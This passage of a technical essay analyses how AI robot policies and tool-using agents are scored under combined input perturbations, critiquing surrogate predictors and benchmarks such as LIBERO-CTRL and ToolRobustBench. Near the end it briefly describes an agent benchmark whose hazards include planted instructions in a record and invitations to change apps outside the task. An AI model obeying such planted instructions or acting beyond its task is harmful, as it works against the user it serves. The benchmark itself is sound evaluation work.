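The configuration (2, 4, 3), with darkening at level 2, compression error at level 4 and blur at level 3, is untested. It falls into a leaf that contains at least one tested configuration, in which at least one perturbation is absent. If blur is absent, the leaf's conditions allow blur at level 0 as well as at level 3. Each condition concerns only one perturbation, so the leaf also contains the tested pair (2, 4, 0). All tested configurations in the leaf have the same score, so the tree gives (2, 4, 3) the score of (2, 4, 0).

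The same reasoning applies to any number of perturbations, whichever one is absent. Each tree gives a higher-order configuration the score of one of the pairs it contains, at the same severity levels. The forest of 100 trees would then do little more than use the score of one pair and leave out the remaining perturbations.

The predictor gives the following results for examples from earlier sections. The independent perturbations are the ones with a clean accuracy of 0.95 and a score of 0.85 under each perturbation alone.

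| Example | Forest | Log-scale formula | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold example, three perturbations | 0.500 | 0.205 | 0.159 |
| Threshold example, four perturbations | 0.500 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| Independent perturbations, three | 0.761 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Independent perturbations, ten | 0.761 | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Three perturbations that ruin the same half of the images | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
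| Stop sign with three cues | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

In the threshold example, the forest predicts three times the true score for three perturbations and more than 20 times the true score for four. With independent perturbations, its error grows from 8 points for three to 45 points for ten, because its prediction stays at the level of a pair no matter how many perturbations the tester adds. The good results on three and four perturbations therefore give little reason to trust the forest on ten.

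When all three perturbations ruin the same images, the forest is exactly right and the log-scale formula is badly wrong. Copying a pair's score causes little error when the remaining perturbations add little damage, or when the pair has already brought the score close to the floor. High-severity regions may often be like this, which could partly explain why the error in the hardest block was not larger.

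If each third-order prediction is a pair's score, then every third-order score on CIFAR-10 was within 5 points of the score of one of its pairs, so adding the third perturbation to that pair must have done little further damage. It presumably did more on the digits and traffic signs.

Copying pairs may also explain part of the advantage over random selection. A forest trained on all the pairs predicts a triple using the right severity for two perturbations and ignoring the third, whereas one trained on random configurations may copy a configuration with the wrong severity for all three. A smoother surrogate, which averages over neighbouring configurations, might make better use of random tests. The comparison would have to be repeated with such a surrogate before testers could rely on low-order tests being generally better.

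### Simpler methods that the evaluation leaves out

Arif and colleagues compare the forest with full testing and with random selection. In preliminary experiments, they also tried gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and Bayesian networks, which reached comparable accuracy but needed more data. They don't report how well any simple formula, including one based on pairs, predicts the same scores. They propose multiplying single scores when a chi-squared test finds no interaction, but they don't report the product's errors or the test's outcome. We therefore don't know whether the forest is more accurate than a calculation that needs no training.

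Predicting a triple's score from the lowest score among its three pairs should be at least as accurate as the forest on every triple, apart from sampling error. This assumes that the inference about the forest's settings is right and that adding a perturbation never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Under those assumptions, the triple's score can't be higher than the lowest pair score, and the forest's prediction can't be lower than it.

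The forest's prediction can be much too high. Suppose a model has perfect clean accuracy and scores 0.30 under compression error, 0.95 under blur and 0.95 under noise. It scores 0.05 under blur and noise together, and 0.28 when either is combined with compression error. Compression error has the largest overall effect, so each tree splits on it first and later separates off one of the pairs that include it. The forest then predicts 0.28 for all three perturbations together, although accuracy there can be at most 0.05, the score already measured for blur and noise.

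A tester may not need a surrogate to estimate the average accuracy over a region. They can instead run the model 1,000 times, each time with a randomly chosen image and a randomly chosen configuration from the region. The fraction of correct answers has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, however many perturbations there are. TestifAI's error on the hardest block reached 11 points on one of the benchmarks, after at least 45,000 runs. The advantage of TestifAI is that the user can query many regions afterwards without running the model again.

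Even for individual configurations, direct testing on fewer images is competitive when there are only three perturbations. Running all 216 configurations on 1,000 images each takes 216,000 runs and gives every score to within the same standard error of 1.6 points. TestifAI used 600,000 runs on the digits and 845,000 on CIFAR-10. It could also use fewer images per test, but testing three perturbations directly already takes little compute, so there is little to save. Prediction is more valuable with many perturbations, but the evidence for the forest doesn't extend to that case.

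Data for a fairer comparison now exist. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tested all 1,296 configurations of four perturbations on each of four benchmarks: one of photographs, one of question pairs and two of programming problems. It used the results to search for severe failures on inputs that still resemble the originals, and did not report how well TestifAI would have predicted the results. But anyone with the full results could train the forest on the 171 scores for configurations with at most two perturbations, then compare it with the lowest pair score and the pair-based formulas.

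Accuracy under three or four perturbations is worth predicting well in these data. For each benchmark and each of two measures of similarity, the researchers listed the configurations with the best trade-offs between lowering accuracy and preserving the input. Of the 170 entries on these lists, 78 had three or four perturbations. That is fewer than expected by chance, since such configurations make up 87% of the space, but a tester who ran only singles and pairs would have had to rely on predictions for nearly half the entries.

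### Predicting scores below those of the pairs

A surrogate can predict scores lower than any in its training data if it includes a formula for the overall trend. Zhang and colleagues first fit a regression, which may include interaction terms, and then train a random forest on its errors. They add the two outputs to get the final prediction. The regression can extend a trend beyond the range of the training data, and the forest corrects for irregularities within that range.

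In one test of this, they trained the methods on concrete mixtures with a low ratio of cement to water and predicted the strength of mixtures with a higher ratio. The combined method was far more accurate than an ordinary forest. *Progression* (2024) reports a similar weakness in simulated data. An ordinary forest predicted constant values beyond the training range and did worst of the four methods compared. A version that fits straight lines within the forest did much better.

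For robustness scores, the regression could use the log or probit scale, with a term for each perturbation and each pair. In the threshold example, a probit regression would predict the third-order score exactly, so the forest would have nothing to correct. But a regression can also continue a trend too far, as the log-scale formula did when it predicted too high a survival rate for the six cancer drugs. A forest that copied a pair's result would also have predicted too high a rate, but by less.

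## Correct averages and wrong individual cases

A success rate doesn't show which cases fail. As in the earlier robot example, if two perturbations each leave 75% success, between 50% and 75% of cases pass both single tests, depending on how much the failures overlap. The uncertainty grows with the number of perturbations. If six perturbations each leave 90% success, between 40% and 90% of cases pass all six single tests.

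A tester can remove this uncertainty by recording the result of every case, but combining the perturbations may still change some results. Sawada and Kasahara designed the benchmark LIBERO-CTRL to measure both how much the single-test failures overlap and what changes when the perturbations are combined.

### The experiment

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, for example putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Sawada and Kasahara tested six *policies*, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policies range from 0.68 million to 7.5 billion parameters. Four succeed on more than 93% of the unperturbed tasks, and the other two, SmolVLA and PredVLA, succeed on 76% and 79%.

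The six kinds of perturbation move the camera, change the lighting, shift the arm's starting position, degrade the image, make the arm's movements depart from its commands, or reword the instruction. Each has three severity levels. At the strongest level, the camera swings by up to 28 degrees and the light's intensity can change by a factor of four.

A case consists of a task, a starting state and one setting for each perturbation. Sawada and Kasahara fixed ten cases for each of 40 tasks before testing any policy, giving 400 cases per severity level. They ran each policy on every case seven times, once under each of the six perturbations alone and once under all six together at the same settings. With three severity levels, that is 8,400 runs per policy.

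They then compare three numbers:

- $S_{\text{indep}}$ is the product of the six single success rates.
- $S_{\text{conj}}$ is the share of cases that succeed in all six single tests.
- $S_{\text{sim}}$ is the success rate with all six perturbations applied together.

The gap between the observed rate and the product splits exactly into two parts:

$$S_{\text{sim}}-S_{\text{indep}}=\underbrace{(S_{\text{conj}}-S_{\text{indep}})}_{D}+\underbrace{(S_{\text{sim}}-S_{\text{conj}})}_{I}$$

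$D$ measures *shared vulnerability*. It is positive when failures on the single tests overlap more than they would by chance, and the tester can calculate it without running the combination. $I$ is the net change when the perturbations act together. It equals the rate of compensated successes (cases that fail at least one single test but pass the combination) minus the rate of emergent failures (cases that pass every single test but fail the combination).

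$D$ was positive at all three severity levels for the five policies that Sawada and Kasahara plot. It was 4.6 percentage points for OpenVLA-OFT at the mildest level. $D$ can be positive even if the perturbations don't exploit the same weakness, because the raw product counts clean errors once for every perturbation. For example, if a policy always fails on the same 5% of cases and all six perturbations are harmless, $D$ is more than 21 points.

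A positive $D$ and a negative $I$ can also partly cancel. The product of the rates may then be closer to the combined result than the count of survivors is, even though the product uses less information.

### How many cases changed

The table shows five of the 18 combinations of policy and severity. Some of the separate rates follow from the published totals and net differences.

| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Cases changed | Net difference $I$, in points |
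|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75% | 8.75% | 18.5% | −1.00 |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.50% | 12.50% | 29.0% | −4.00 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, middle | 13.50% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 |
| π0.5, middle | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.5% | −7.00 |
| VLA-JEPA, middle | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.5% | −11.00 |

For OpenVLA-OFT at middle severity, the two kinds of error almost cancelled out. Of the 400 cases, 54 were emergent failures and 55 were compensated successes, so the number of survivors was within one of the number of combined successes. The predictions for 109 individual cases were still wrong.

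For UniVLA, 116 cases changed, and the net difference of −4 points was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This does not show that the average was right, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −10.00 to +2.25 points. The interval is wide partly because Sawada and Kasahara resample whole tasks to allow for similarities between the ten cases in each task.

The net difference was distinguishable from zero in 10 of the 18 combinations, so the average was often wrong too. VLA-JEPA at middle severity had the most changed cases, with almost twice as many emergent failures as compensated successes.

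At mild severity, 75% of VLA-JEPA's failures under the combination were emergent. The published rates are enough to reconstruct the full count:

| Result in the six single tests | Combination succeeded | Combination failed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all six | 313 | 39 |
| Failed at least one | 35 | 13 |

The 75% is less surprising given that 88% of all cases had passed all the single tests. If the single tests had not helped predict which cases would fail in combination, about 88% of the combined failures would have been emergent. They did help, but only slightly. Cases that had failed at least one single test failed the combination 27% of the time, compared with 11% for the rest. The single and combined results disagreed on 18.5% of cases, compared with about 22% for two unrelated sets of results with the same success rates.

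### How much could be chance

Some policies choose their movements partly at random, so the same case can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Each case in LIBERO-CTRL had only one run per condition. An apparent emergent failure might therefore be a case that by chance passed the single tests or failed the combined one.

Randomness alone can produce numbers like those in the table. If a robot fails at random in 3% of runs under any one perturbation, and the perturbations act independently, it would succeed in 0.97⁶ = 83.3% of runs under all six. The share of cases that pass all six single tests would also be 83.3%, so the net difference would be zero. But 13.9% of cases would be emergent failures and another 13.9% compensated successes, so 27.8% would change, even though all cases are equally hard and the perturbations don't interact on the relative scale.

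Random failures can also bias the net difference upwards, because a case needs six successful runs to pass the single tests and only one to pass the combination. If the perturbations have no effect and a robot succeeds in 98% of runs, 88.6% of cases will pass all six single tests and 98% will pass the combination, a net difference of +9.4 points. This effect might explain SmolVLA's net difference of +5.50 points at middle severity, since SmolVLA fails almost a quarter of the unperturbed runs.

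To check the effect of randomness, Sawada and Kasahara repeated all 8,400 perturbed runs with new random seeds for the three policies that act partly at random (π0.5, SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA). The rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 points and the rate of compensated successes by at most 2.75. The net differences between the two rates were less stable. At middle severity, π0.5's difference shrank from −7.00 to −3.00 points, and SmolVLA's was no longer distinguishable from zero. The larger differences persisted, including VLA-JEPA's at the middle and strongest levels.

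Sawada and Kasahara compare only the rates in the replication, so it shows that the rates were not a fluke of one set of seeds, but not whether the same cases fail each time. The imaginary robot above would also pass this check. A second set of its runs would again give about 56 emergent failures in 400 cases, but only about 8 of them would also have been emergent failures in the first set. Sawada and Kasahara have released the result of every run, so if that includes the replication, anyone can count how many emergent failures recur.

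Other experiments suggest that average rates can repeat well when individual results don't. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, reran VLA-JEPA with new seeds on LIBERO tasks in which they had moved the target object. The success rates for each task and position, averaged over 60 runs, had a 0.99 correlation with the original rates. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, used a physical arm to test trained models twice on the same ten arrangements of objects. The result changed in 40 of the 120 repeated cases. If each run had been an independent draw at the model's average success rate, 44 would have changed.

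Cowling's models failed much more often than most of the LIBERO policies, which leaves more room for random changes, so the figure of 40 in 120 can't be applied directly to those policies. Language-model agents have the same problem. In *AgentRewind* (2026), agents attempted each task three times under the same setup, and all three attempts had the same result in only 75% of 656 comparisons.

Random choices by the policy can't explain the figures for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, which Sawada and Kasahara do not list among the policies that act at random. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) also found that OpenVLA-OFT's actions were deterministic in the setting it tested. The simulator can still add variation. When *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published model with its published seeds in another simulator, scores on some tasks differed from the originals by more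 than 27%. The paper suggests small changes in lighting and shadows as one possible cause.

Faulty matching could also make cases appear to change. In *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Islam (2026) found that if several simulations run in parallel, when one attempt ends can affect the next one's starting state. Two runs with the same episode number may then begin differently. Islam demonstrated this with stand-in controllers rather than real policies, so it is a reason to check the starting states but not evidence that LIBERO-CTRL has this fault.

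A more direct check is to run the same condition twice and count the cases whose outcomes change. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) does this for OpenVLA-OFT, measuring background variation with a second run of the unmodified policy. It also logs a fingerprint of each starting state to verify the matching. For LIBERO-CTRL, the useful comparison would be between two runs of the six-perturbation test. If those runs disagreed with each other on nearly as many cases as the single tests disagree with the combined test, most of the apparent emergent failures would not be stable properties of those cases.

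Even a deterministic policy may be so sensitive that a tiny change in the starting position reverses the result. Its emergent failures would then recur in an exact rerun. But no two starts are identical on a real robot, so a tester would be very unlikely to predict which cases those failures affect there.

### What the design leaves out

All the runs were in simulation with one type of robot arm, and some of the policies had few successes to study. PredVLA almost always fails when the instruction is reworded. Its success rate under all six perturbations was 1.2% at the mildest level and close to zero at the others, and at most 1.25% of its cases changed. Because this is a floor effect, it isn't evidence that PredVLA's single-perturbation tests predict the combination well. UniVLA has a similar problem at the strongest level, where its success rate is 3.8% when the camera is moved. At most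 3.8% of its cases can pass all the single-perturbation tests, so at most 3.8% can be emergent failures.

Six perturbations can form 57 combinations of two or more, and LIBERO-CTRL also covers only one of them. The emergent failures might all come from a single harmful pair, such as a moved camera with a shifted arm, or they might appear only when four or five perturbations are combined. The results therefore don't show whether adding tests of the 15 pairs to the single tests would help predict these failures.

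Running all 56 missing combinations would take 22,400 runs per policy at each severity level. Running only the pairs would take 6,000 and would show how many of the emergent failures already appear with two perturbations.

### Correlated sensitivity is not interaction

Researchers sometimes report that a model's robustness to one perturbation correlates with its robustness to another. These correlations usually come from experiments that apply each perturbation separately, so they don't measure robustness to combinations.

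*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on professional and software tasks with 12 kinds of perturbation. Each kind removes necessary information, adds irrelevant information or introduces an error in one of four sources: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the tool descriptions. Across ten models, the average score fell by 22% of its unperturbed value on one benchmark and 26% on the other.

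Xu and colleagues then asked whether different perturbations hurt the same tasks. Using 75 combinations of model and task, they correlated the losses from each kind of perturbation with the losses from every other kind, after adjusting for the model and its clean score. The average correlation was 0.45 for perturbations of the same source, 0.37 for those that shared only the type of alteration, and 0.39 for those that shared neither. They conclude that the source matters more than the type, but the difference is small and the lower end of its confidence interval rounds to 0.00. Almost all the correlations are positive, so some tasks are fragile in general.

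This is closer to the shared vulnerability that $D$ measures than to the change that $I$ measures. A positive correlation suggests that more cases will survive all the single-perturbation tests than the product of the rates implies. It gives no information about cases that survive all those tests but fail under the combination. Xu and colleagues leave combined perturbations to future work.

One of their examples shows how such a failure could arise. They deleted a company's valuation multiple from an agent's notes but left it in a slide deck. In a separate perturbation, they changed a tool's description so that it seemed unable to read some files. An agent might cope with either problem alone, using the deck when the number is missing from its notes and the notes when the tool is misdescribed. If both problems occur together and the misdescribed tool is the one that opens the deck, the agent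 may have no way to find the number. Its accuracy would not fall in either single test, so there would be no losses to correlate.

An earlier measure of correlated robustness compares models with different training. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, wanted to know whether benchmarks such as ImageNet-C give too much weight to similar corruptions. They trained one copy of an image classifier on ordinary images, a second with images under corruption $c_1$ added, and a third with images under corruption $c_2$ added. If $R_c^{m}$ is model $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy, the *corruption overlapping score* is

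$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the models trained on $c_1$ and $c_2$, and "std" is the ordinary model. Each fraction divides the benefit of training on the other corruption by the benefit of training on the one being tested. Suppose the ordinary model keeps half its accuracy under either blur or noise. Training on noise raises the share kept under noise to 0.90, and training on blur raises it to 0.65, so one fraction is 0.15/0.40. If training on blur raises the share kept under blur to 0.80, and training on noise raises it to 0.60, the other fraction is 0.10/0.30, and the score is 0.35.

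Laugros and colleagues found that the noises in ImageNet-C overlap heavily, and that corruptions that damage texture, such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, also overlap. They added two corruptions, a uniform border around the image and a square that hides part of it, and neither overlapped with any corruption in ImageNet-C. Three of four models designed to resist corruption did worse than an ordinary model on both of the added corruptions.

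These scores help in choosing a varied set of single tests. They can't predict accuracy on a noisy image with a square over part of it, because no image in the experiment had two corruptions. A high score shows that training against one corruption also helps with the other, but not that one model fails on the same images under both.

### When an average is enough

An accurate average is enough when every failure does about the same harm and nobody needs to know which cases will fail. A warehouse operator who wants to know how often a person will have to help a robot needs only the failure rate. For VLA-JEPA at mild severity, counting the cases that passed every single test would have predicted 88% success, and the actual rate was 87%.

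The same tests would be a poor guide to which jobs to give the robot. If the operator excluded the 48 cases that failed at least one single test, the failure rate under the combination would fall only from 13% to 11%. The operator would lose 35 cases that the robot completed and keep 39 of the 52 failures. An engineer who repaired only the weaknesses found in the single tests would also miss most of the failures.

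When the combination of interest is known in advance, testing it directly is better than predicting the result. In LIBERO-CTRL, that takes 400 runs at each severity level, compared with 2,400 for the six single tests. If the policy acts at random, one run per case is not enough to tell which cases are safe. A case that fails half the time has only a 3% chance of passing five runs in a row, so the tester should repeat the cases where a failure would be serious.

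## Robots and tool-using agents under combined perturbations

LIBERO-CTRL tests perturbations singly and all six at once, but not in pairs. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on pairs for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the policies in that benchmark. Its six perturbations rearrange the objects, change the background, alter the lighting, move the camera, shift the arm's starting position or degrade the image. The researchers ran 2,000 trials under each perturbation and each of the 15 pairs. They left out reworded instructions because the policy largely ignores its instructions, so a good score under rewording can be misleading.

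### All 15 pairs fall below the relative product

Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate without perturbations, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates under each perturbation alone, $s_{11}$ the rate under both, and $S$ the sum of all four. Fei and colleagues divide each rate by $S$, treat the results as probabilities and compute a covariance, which they call the *compositionality gap*:

$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}}{S}-\frac{s_{10}+s_{11}}{S}\cdot\frac{s_{01}+s_{11}}{S}$$

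Putting both terms over $S^2$ and writing $S$ out in full, most of the products cancel:

$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{S^2}=\frac{s_{00}}{S^2}\left(s_{11}-\frac{s_{10}s_{01}}{s_{00}}\right)$$

The bracket is the observed score minus the relative product, and the factor in front is always positive, so the sign of $\Delta$ shows whether the relative product rule predicts too high or too low a score. The size of $\Delta$ is harder to interpret. For a changed background with a moved camera, $\Delta$ is only −0.016, although the observed score is 12.9 percentage points below the rule's prediction.

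The table compares the observed scores with two rules, using the policy's clean score of 97.1%. The last column gives the published p-values.

| Pair | Adding on the probit scale | Observed | Relative product | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, camera | 26.0% | 37.7% | 50.6% | below 0.001 |
| Background, noise | 39.8% | 51.1% | 63.1% | below 0.001 |
| Lighting, camera | 21.4% | 39.7% | 48.4% | below 0.001 |
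| Layout, noise | 22.6% | 44.6% | 52.8% | 0.002 |
| Arm position, noise | 5.4% | 22.2% | 28.8% | below 0.001 |
| Lighting, noise | 34.1% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.033 |
| Layout, camera | 12.8% | 36.0% | 42.3% | 0.006 |
| Layout, background | 40.1% | 57.0% | 63.4% | 0.043 |
| Camera, noise | 12.6% | 36.7% | 42.2% | 0.019 |
| Background, lighting | 53.7% | 67.1% | 72.5% | 0.12 |
| Background, arm position | 13.5% | 30.0% | 34.5% | 0.027 |
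| Layout, arm position | 5.5% | 24.4% | 28.9% | 0.013 |
| Camera, arm position | 2.3% | 19.1% | 23.1% | 0.009 |
| Layout, lighting | 34.4% | 57.2% | 60.7% | 0.27 |
| Lighting, arm position | 10.5% | 29.7% | 33.1% | 0.095 |

Every pair scores below the relative product, by 6.6 points on average. The clean score comes from a separate set of runs, but even a clean score of 100% would give predictions above all 15 observed scores. The background pairs show the interaction most clearly. A new background removes 12% of the policy's successes when nothing else has changed, but 34% when the camera has also moved.

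Every pair also scores above the probit prediction, by 18 points on average, so the sign of the interaction again depends on the prediction rule. For this policy, the relative product predicts scores much better than the probit rule does, though its predictions are consistently too high.

Three of the 15 p-values are above 0.05, but the test used is too conservative. It compares only the numbers of successes and treats each as if it had no upper limit. Each count comes from a fixed 2,000 trials, so it varies less than the test assumes, especially when the success rate is high. If the trials are independent, all 15 differences are more than two standard errors from zero, and the p-value for background and lighting falls from 0.12 to about 0.0003.

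Fei and colleagues conclude that current models lack mechanisms to capture "higher-order dependencies". But they tested at most two perturbations at a time, so their results don't show whether pairs predict triples. Their scores do give predictions that someone could test. For background, camera and noise together, the relative product of the single scores predicts 37%, while the log-scale formula applied to the pairs predicts 20%.

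### A spare camera

Some of these policies use images from two cameras, one fixed in the room and one on the robot's wrist. Fei and colleagues replaced the images with black frames for three such policies. The policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts when only the fixed camera's view was black, but success fell to nearly zero when both views were.

A stop sign has the same kind of redundancy, because drivers can recognise it by its colour, shape or wording. The experiment did not black out the wrist view alone, so we can't calculate the actual interaction. But suppose that doing so also left the best of the three policies at 67.3%. With a clean score of 97%, the relative product would predict 47% when both views are blacked out, while the true figure is close to zero. Blacking out both cameras removes all visual information, so it illustrates redundancy clearly but isn't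 a fair test of robustness.

OpenVLA-OFT's scores under other single perturbations also depend on the wrist camera. Altered lighting lowered its success by 11.3 points, but by 27.1 points in a version trained without the wrist camera. Moving the fixed camera lowered success by 37.4 points with the wrist camera and 78.5 without it. A tester who expects poor lighting and a dirty wrist lens together can't rely on the 11.3-point figure, because it was measured with a clear wrist view.

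Instructions can be redundant too. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on one of the four groups of tasks, presumably because the scene was enough to identify the task. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object. Rewording an instruction may therefore seem harmless only because the robot can identify the task from the scene.

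### Three collapses in LIBERO-Pro2.0

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports much larger prediction errors. Three of its combinations share a perturbation that changes the shape of an object or container and how one fits into the other. The first adds a recoloured object, the second adds a timing fault between arm and gripper, and the third adds both that timing fault and a new table texture. The five policies scored 70% to 99% under each perturbation alone and 9% to 13% under each combination.

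For the two pairs, the relative product predicts between 50% and 89%. The triple allows a comparison of the two prediction steps, because the benchmark also tested one of the pairs inside it:

| Policy | Relative product of the three singles | Observed: shape and timing | Observed: shape, timing and texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 47.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| π0.5 | 63.5% | 12.1% | 12.9% |
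| Anchor-Align | 60.9% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| FastWAM | 62.0% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 72.7% | 11.7% | 12.1% |

The scores under single perturbations differ from the score under all three by 35 to 61 points, but the score under the pair is within two points of it. The failure was therefore already present with two perturbations.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* lists ten combinations of three perturbations, and five of these triples contain a pair that it also tested. With five policies, that gives 25 comparisons between a triple and a pair. In nine of them, success was already below 2% under the pair, so the third perturbation could hardly lower it further. In 15 of the other 16, the triple scored within three percentage points of the pair. In the remaining comparison, π0.5 succeeded in 22.9% of attempts when the destination moved and the robot lost its grip on the object, but in only 8.3% when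 the object was also recoloured. Recolouring alone lowered the policy's success rate by less than one point.

This is encouraging for prediction from pairs, but the test is weak because the third perturbation was usually mild, such as a reworded instruction or a new texture. Using the pair's score to predict the triple's was therefore bound to work unless there was a strong third-order effect. No triple has all three of its pairs in the list, so the pair-based formulas can't be tested.

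### Were the combined tasks still solvable?

Scores of about one in eight across eight tasks suggest that seven of the tasks may have become nearly impossible. This seems more likely because scores fall by about the same amount whether the shape change is combined with a new colour or a timing fault, which have little in common. Adding any second perturbation to the shape change may have made most of the tasks impossible, perhaps because of how the software builds the combined scene.

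Other results in the same list suggest a problem with how the benchmark combines perturbations. The five policies score about 15% to 23% when an object blocks the destination. When the benchmark also displaces the robot's joints, they score 60% to 81%, close to their scores under the displacement alone, as if the blocking object had never appeared. Repeated commands lower OpenVLA-OFT's score by 27 points when they are the only perturbation, but adding them to degraded images and a reworded instruction doesn't lower it further.

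The opposite pattern appears when the robot loses its grip on the object. Four of the five policies succeed in less than 3% of attempts in every combination that includes this drop, even when the only other change is a restated instruction. FastWAM scores 38.2% with the drop alone and 93.2% with the restatement alone, but 0% with both. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* treats such results as evidence that the ability to recover does not carry over to combinations, but a harsher drop in the combined test would produce the same numbers.

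Six rounds of human review covered 1,648 altered tasks. Applying 42 single perturbations to 40 tasks would give 1,680, so the reviewers probably checked only the single perturbations. One successful human demonstration of each combined task would show that the task is possible. Without those demonstrations, the collapses are good evidence that performance can fall sharply under a combination despite reassuring single tests, but not that the policies caused the failures, since some combined tasks may be impossible.

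### When one fault removes the means of recovering from another

If a task has separate stages, and a fault at one stage does not affect the chance of success at the next, the success rates multiply and there is no interaction on the relative scale. Faults at successive stages interact when the later stage normally catches earlier mistakes or needs something the earlier stage supplies.

Suppose an agent is perfect on clean tasks. A confusing tool name makes it pick the wrong tool in 40% of cases, but it notices from the result and corrects three quarters of these mistakes, for a score of 90%. A separate fault garbles the results, so that the agent reads only 80% of them correctly and can no longer tell when it used the wrong tool. The relative product predicts 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% for both faults together. The agent actually scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, because the garbled results also keep it from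 correcting its wrong choices.

An experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* shows this effect in robots. Its purpose was to find out how much policies benefit from fresh camera images, so it froze the images for a short time, starting just before some other event. Since it also measured the freeze and the event separately, it amounts to a hundred pair tests, covering 20 events for each of five policies. These are some of the results:

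| Policy and event | Event alone | Frozen images alone | Relative product | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, object dropped | 65.3% | 88.1% | 61.7% | 19.4% |
| Cosmos Policy, object dropped | 32.5% | 84.4% | 28.1% | 3.8% |
| π0.5, camera feed lost | 65.8% | 85.6% | 60.4% | 83.8% |
| Cosmos Policy, camera feed lost | 80.8% | 91.9% | 76.2% | 90.0% |
| π0.5, obstacle in the path | 21.1% | 85.6% | 19.4% | 41.3% |
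| Cosmos Policy, obstacle in the path | 9.0% | 82.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% |

Briefly freezing the camera images does little harm in an ordinary attempt. After a drop, however, the robot needs new images to find the object, and all five policies scored below the relative product. When a camera feed was lost, four of the five policies did better with frozen images, probably because the last good image replaced the missing one. The same four also did better with an obstacle when the images froze, perhaps because seeing the obstacle disrupted their movements more than the obstacle itself did.

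For every policy, the average combined score over all 20 events was higher than adding the separate losses would predict. Some of this is a floor effect. Moving the target object leaves OpenVLA-OFT with 5.4% success, so adding a freeze can lower its success rate by at most 5.4 percentage points. Whether a combination does more or less damage than the sum of its separate losses depends heavily on the pair of perturbations, even within one benchmark and one policy.

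### Paired faults in tool calls

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests language models on a single tool call. The model reads a request, chooses a tool, fills in its arguments and interprets the result. Faults can occur in the tool descriptions, the user's request, the returned data or the tool's execution. Seven models averaged 97.9% on clean tasks. Faults in the returned data lowered scores the most, and no model reached 60% on tasks with these faults.

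They then combined faults from two of these sources in five pairs, at medium and heavy severity, so this is another test of singles against pairs. They compare each result with the weaker of the two single scores:

| Severity | Better single score | Weaker single score | Relative product | Observed pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 88.7% | 62.1% | 56% | 44.8% |
| Heavy | 72.2% | 29.2% | 22% | 20.0% |

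The average pair scored 17 points below the lower of its two single-perturbation scores at medium severity and 9 points below it at heavy severity. Zheng and colleagues describe these gaps as evidence of negative interactions, although independent faults would also put a pair below its lower single score. The average pair fell short of the relative product, which is the score expected from independent faults, by about 11 points at medium severity and less than 2 at heavy severity. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying averages taken over all the pairs and models, but they suggest a real interaction at medium severity and little or none at heavy severity.

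The worst pairs combined competing results in the returned data with either lookalike tools or a request containing a conflict. One of the benchmark's clean tasks asks for a metro route from a hotel to an exhibition centre. If the request also mentioned driving but the tool returned only the metro route, the model could still answer correctly. If the request were clear and the tool returned both routes, the model could pick the right one. With both faults present, neither the request nor the returned data would resolve the ambiguity in the other, so the model would have to guess which route to give.

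Two pairs of perturbations produced higher scores than the more harmful perturbation in each pair did alone. The difference was 11.4 points for vague tool descriptions with distracting text at heavy severity, and 7.7 points for a vague request with an unstable tool at medium severity. Zheng and colleagues describe these results as apparent reversals rather than gains in robustness. They point to floor effects, explicit error messages that make a fault easier to recognise, and differences between the tasks in the paired and single tests.

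Small samples add to the problem. Each model had only 16 tasks per pair at each severity, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points. Picking the lower of two noisy single-perturbation scores also makes the baseline too low. If both true scores are 50% and each is measured on 48 tasks, the lower one will average about 46%, and a pair whose true score is also 50% will appear to beat it.

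The choice of pairs also affects the averages. Zheng and colleagues excluded combinations that brought nearly every model to zero, because these don't help to compare models. Their heavy single faults often combine several changes of the same kind, so a heavy pair can contain more than two perturbations if each change is counted separately.

### Three or more perturbations at once

Many agent tests still change one thing at a time, as Xu and colleagues do. Lia and Dipta (2026) go further in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They gave 16 language models tasks in simulated apps, such as email and payments, with four hazards. In the first, someone other than the user asks for a change to the task. In the second, a record contains planted instructions to do something else. The third invites the agent to make changes in an app that the task doesn't involve. In the fourth,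 an action returns an error that leaves it unclear whether the action went through.

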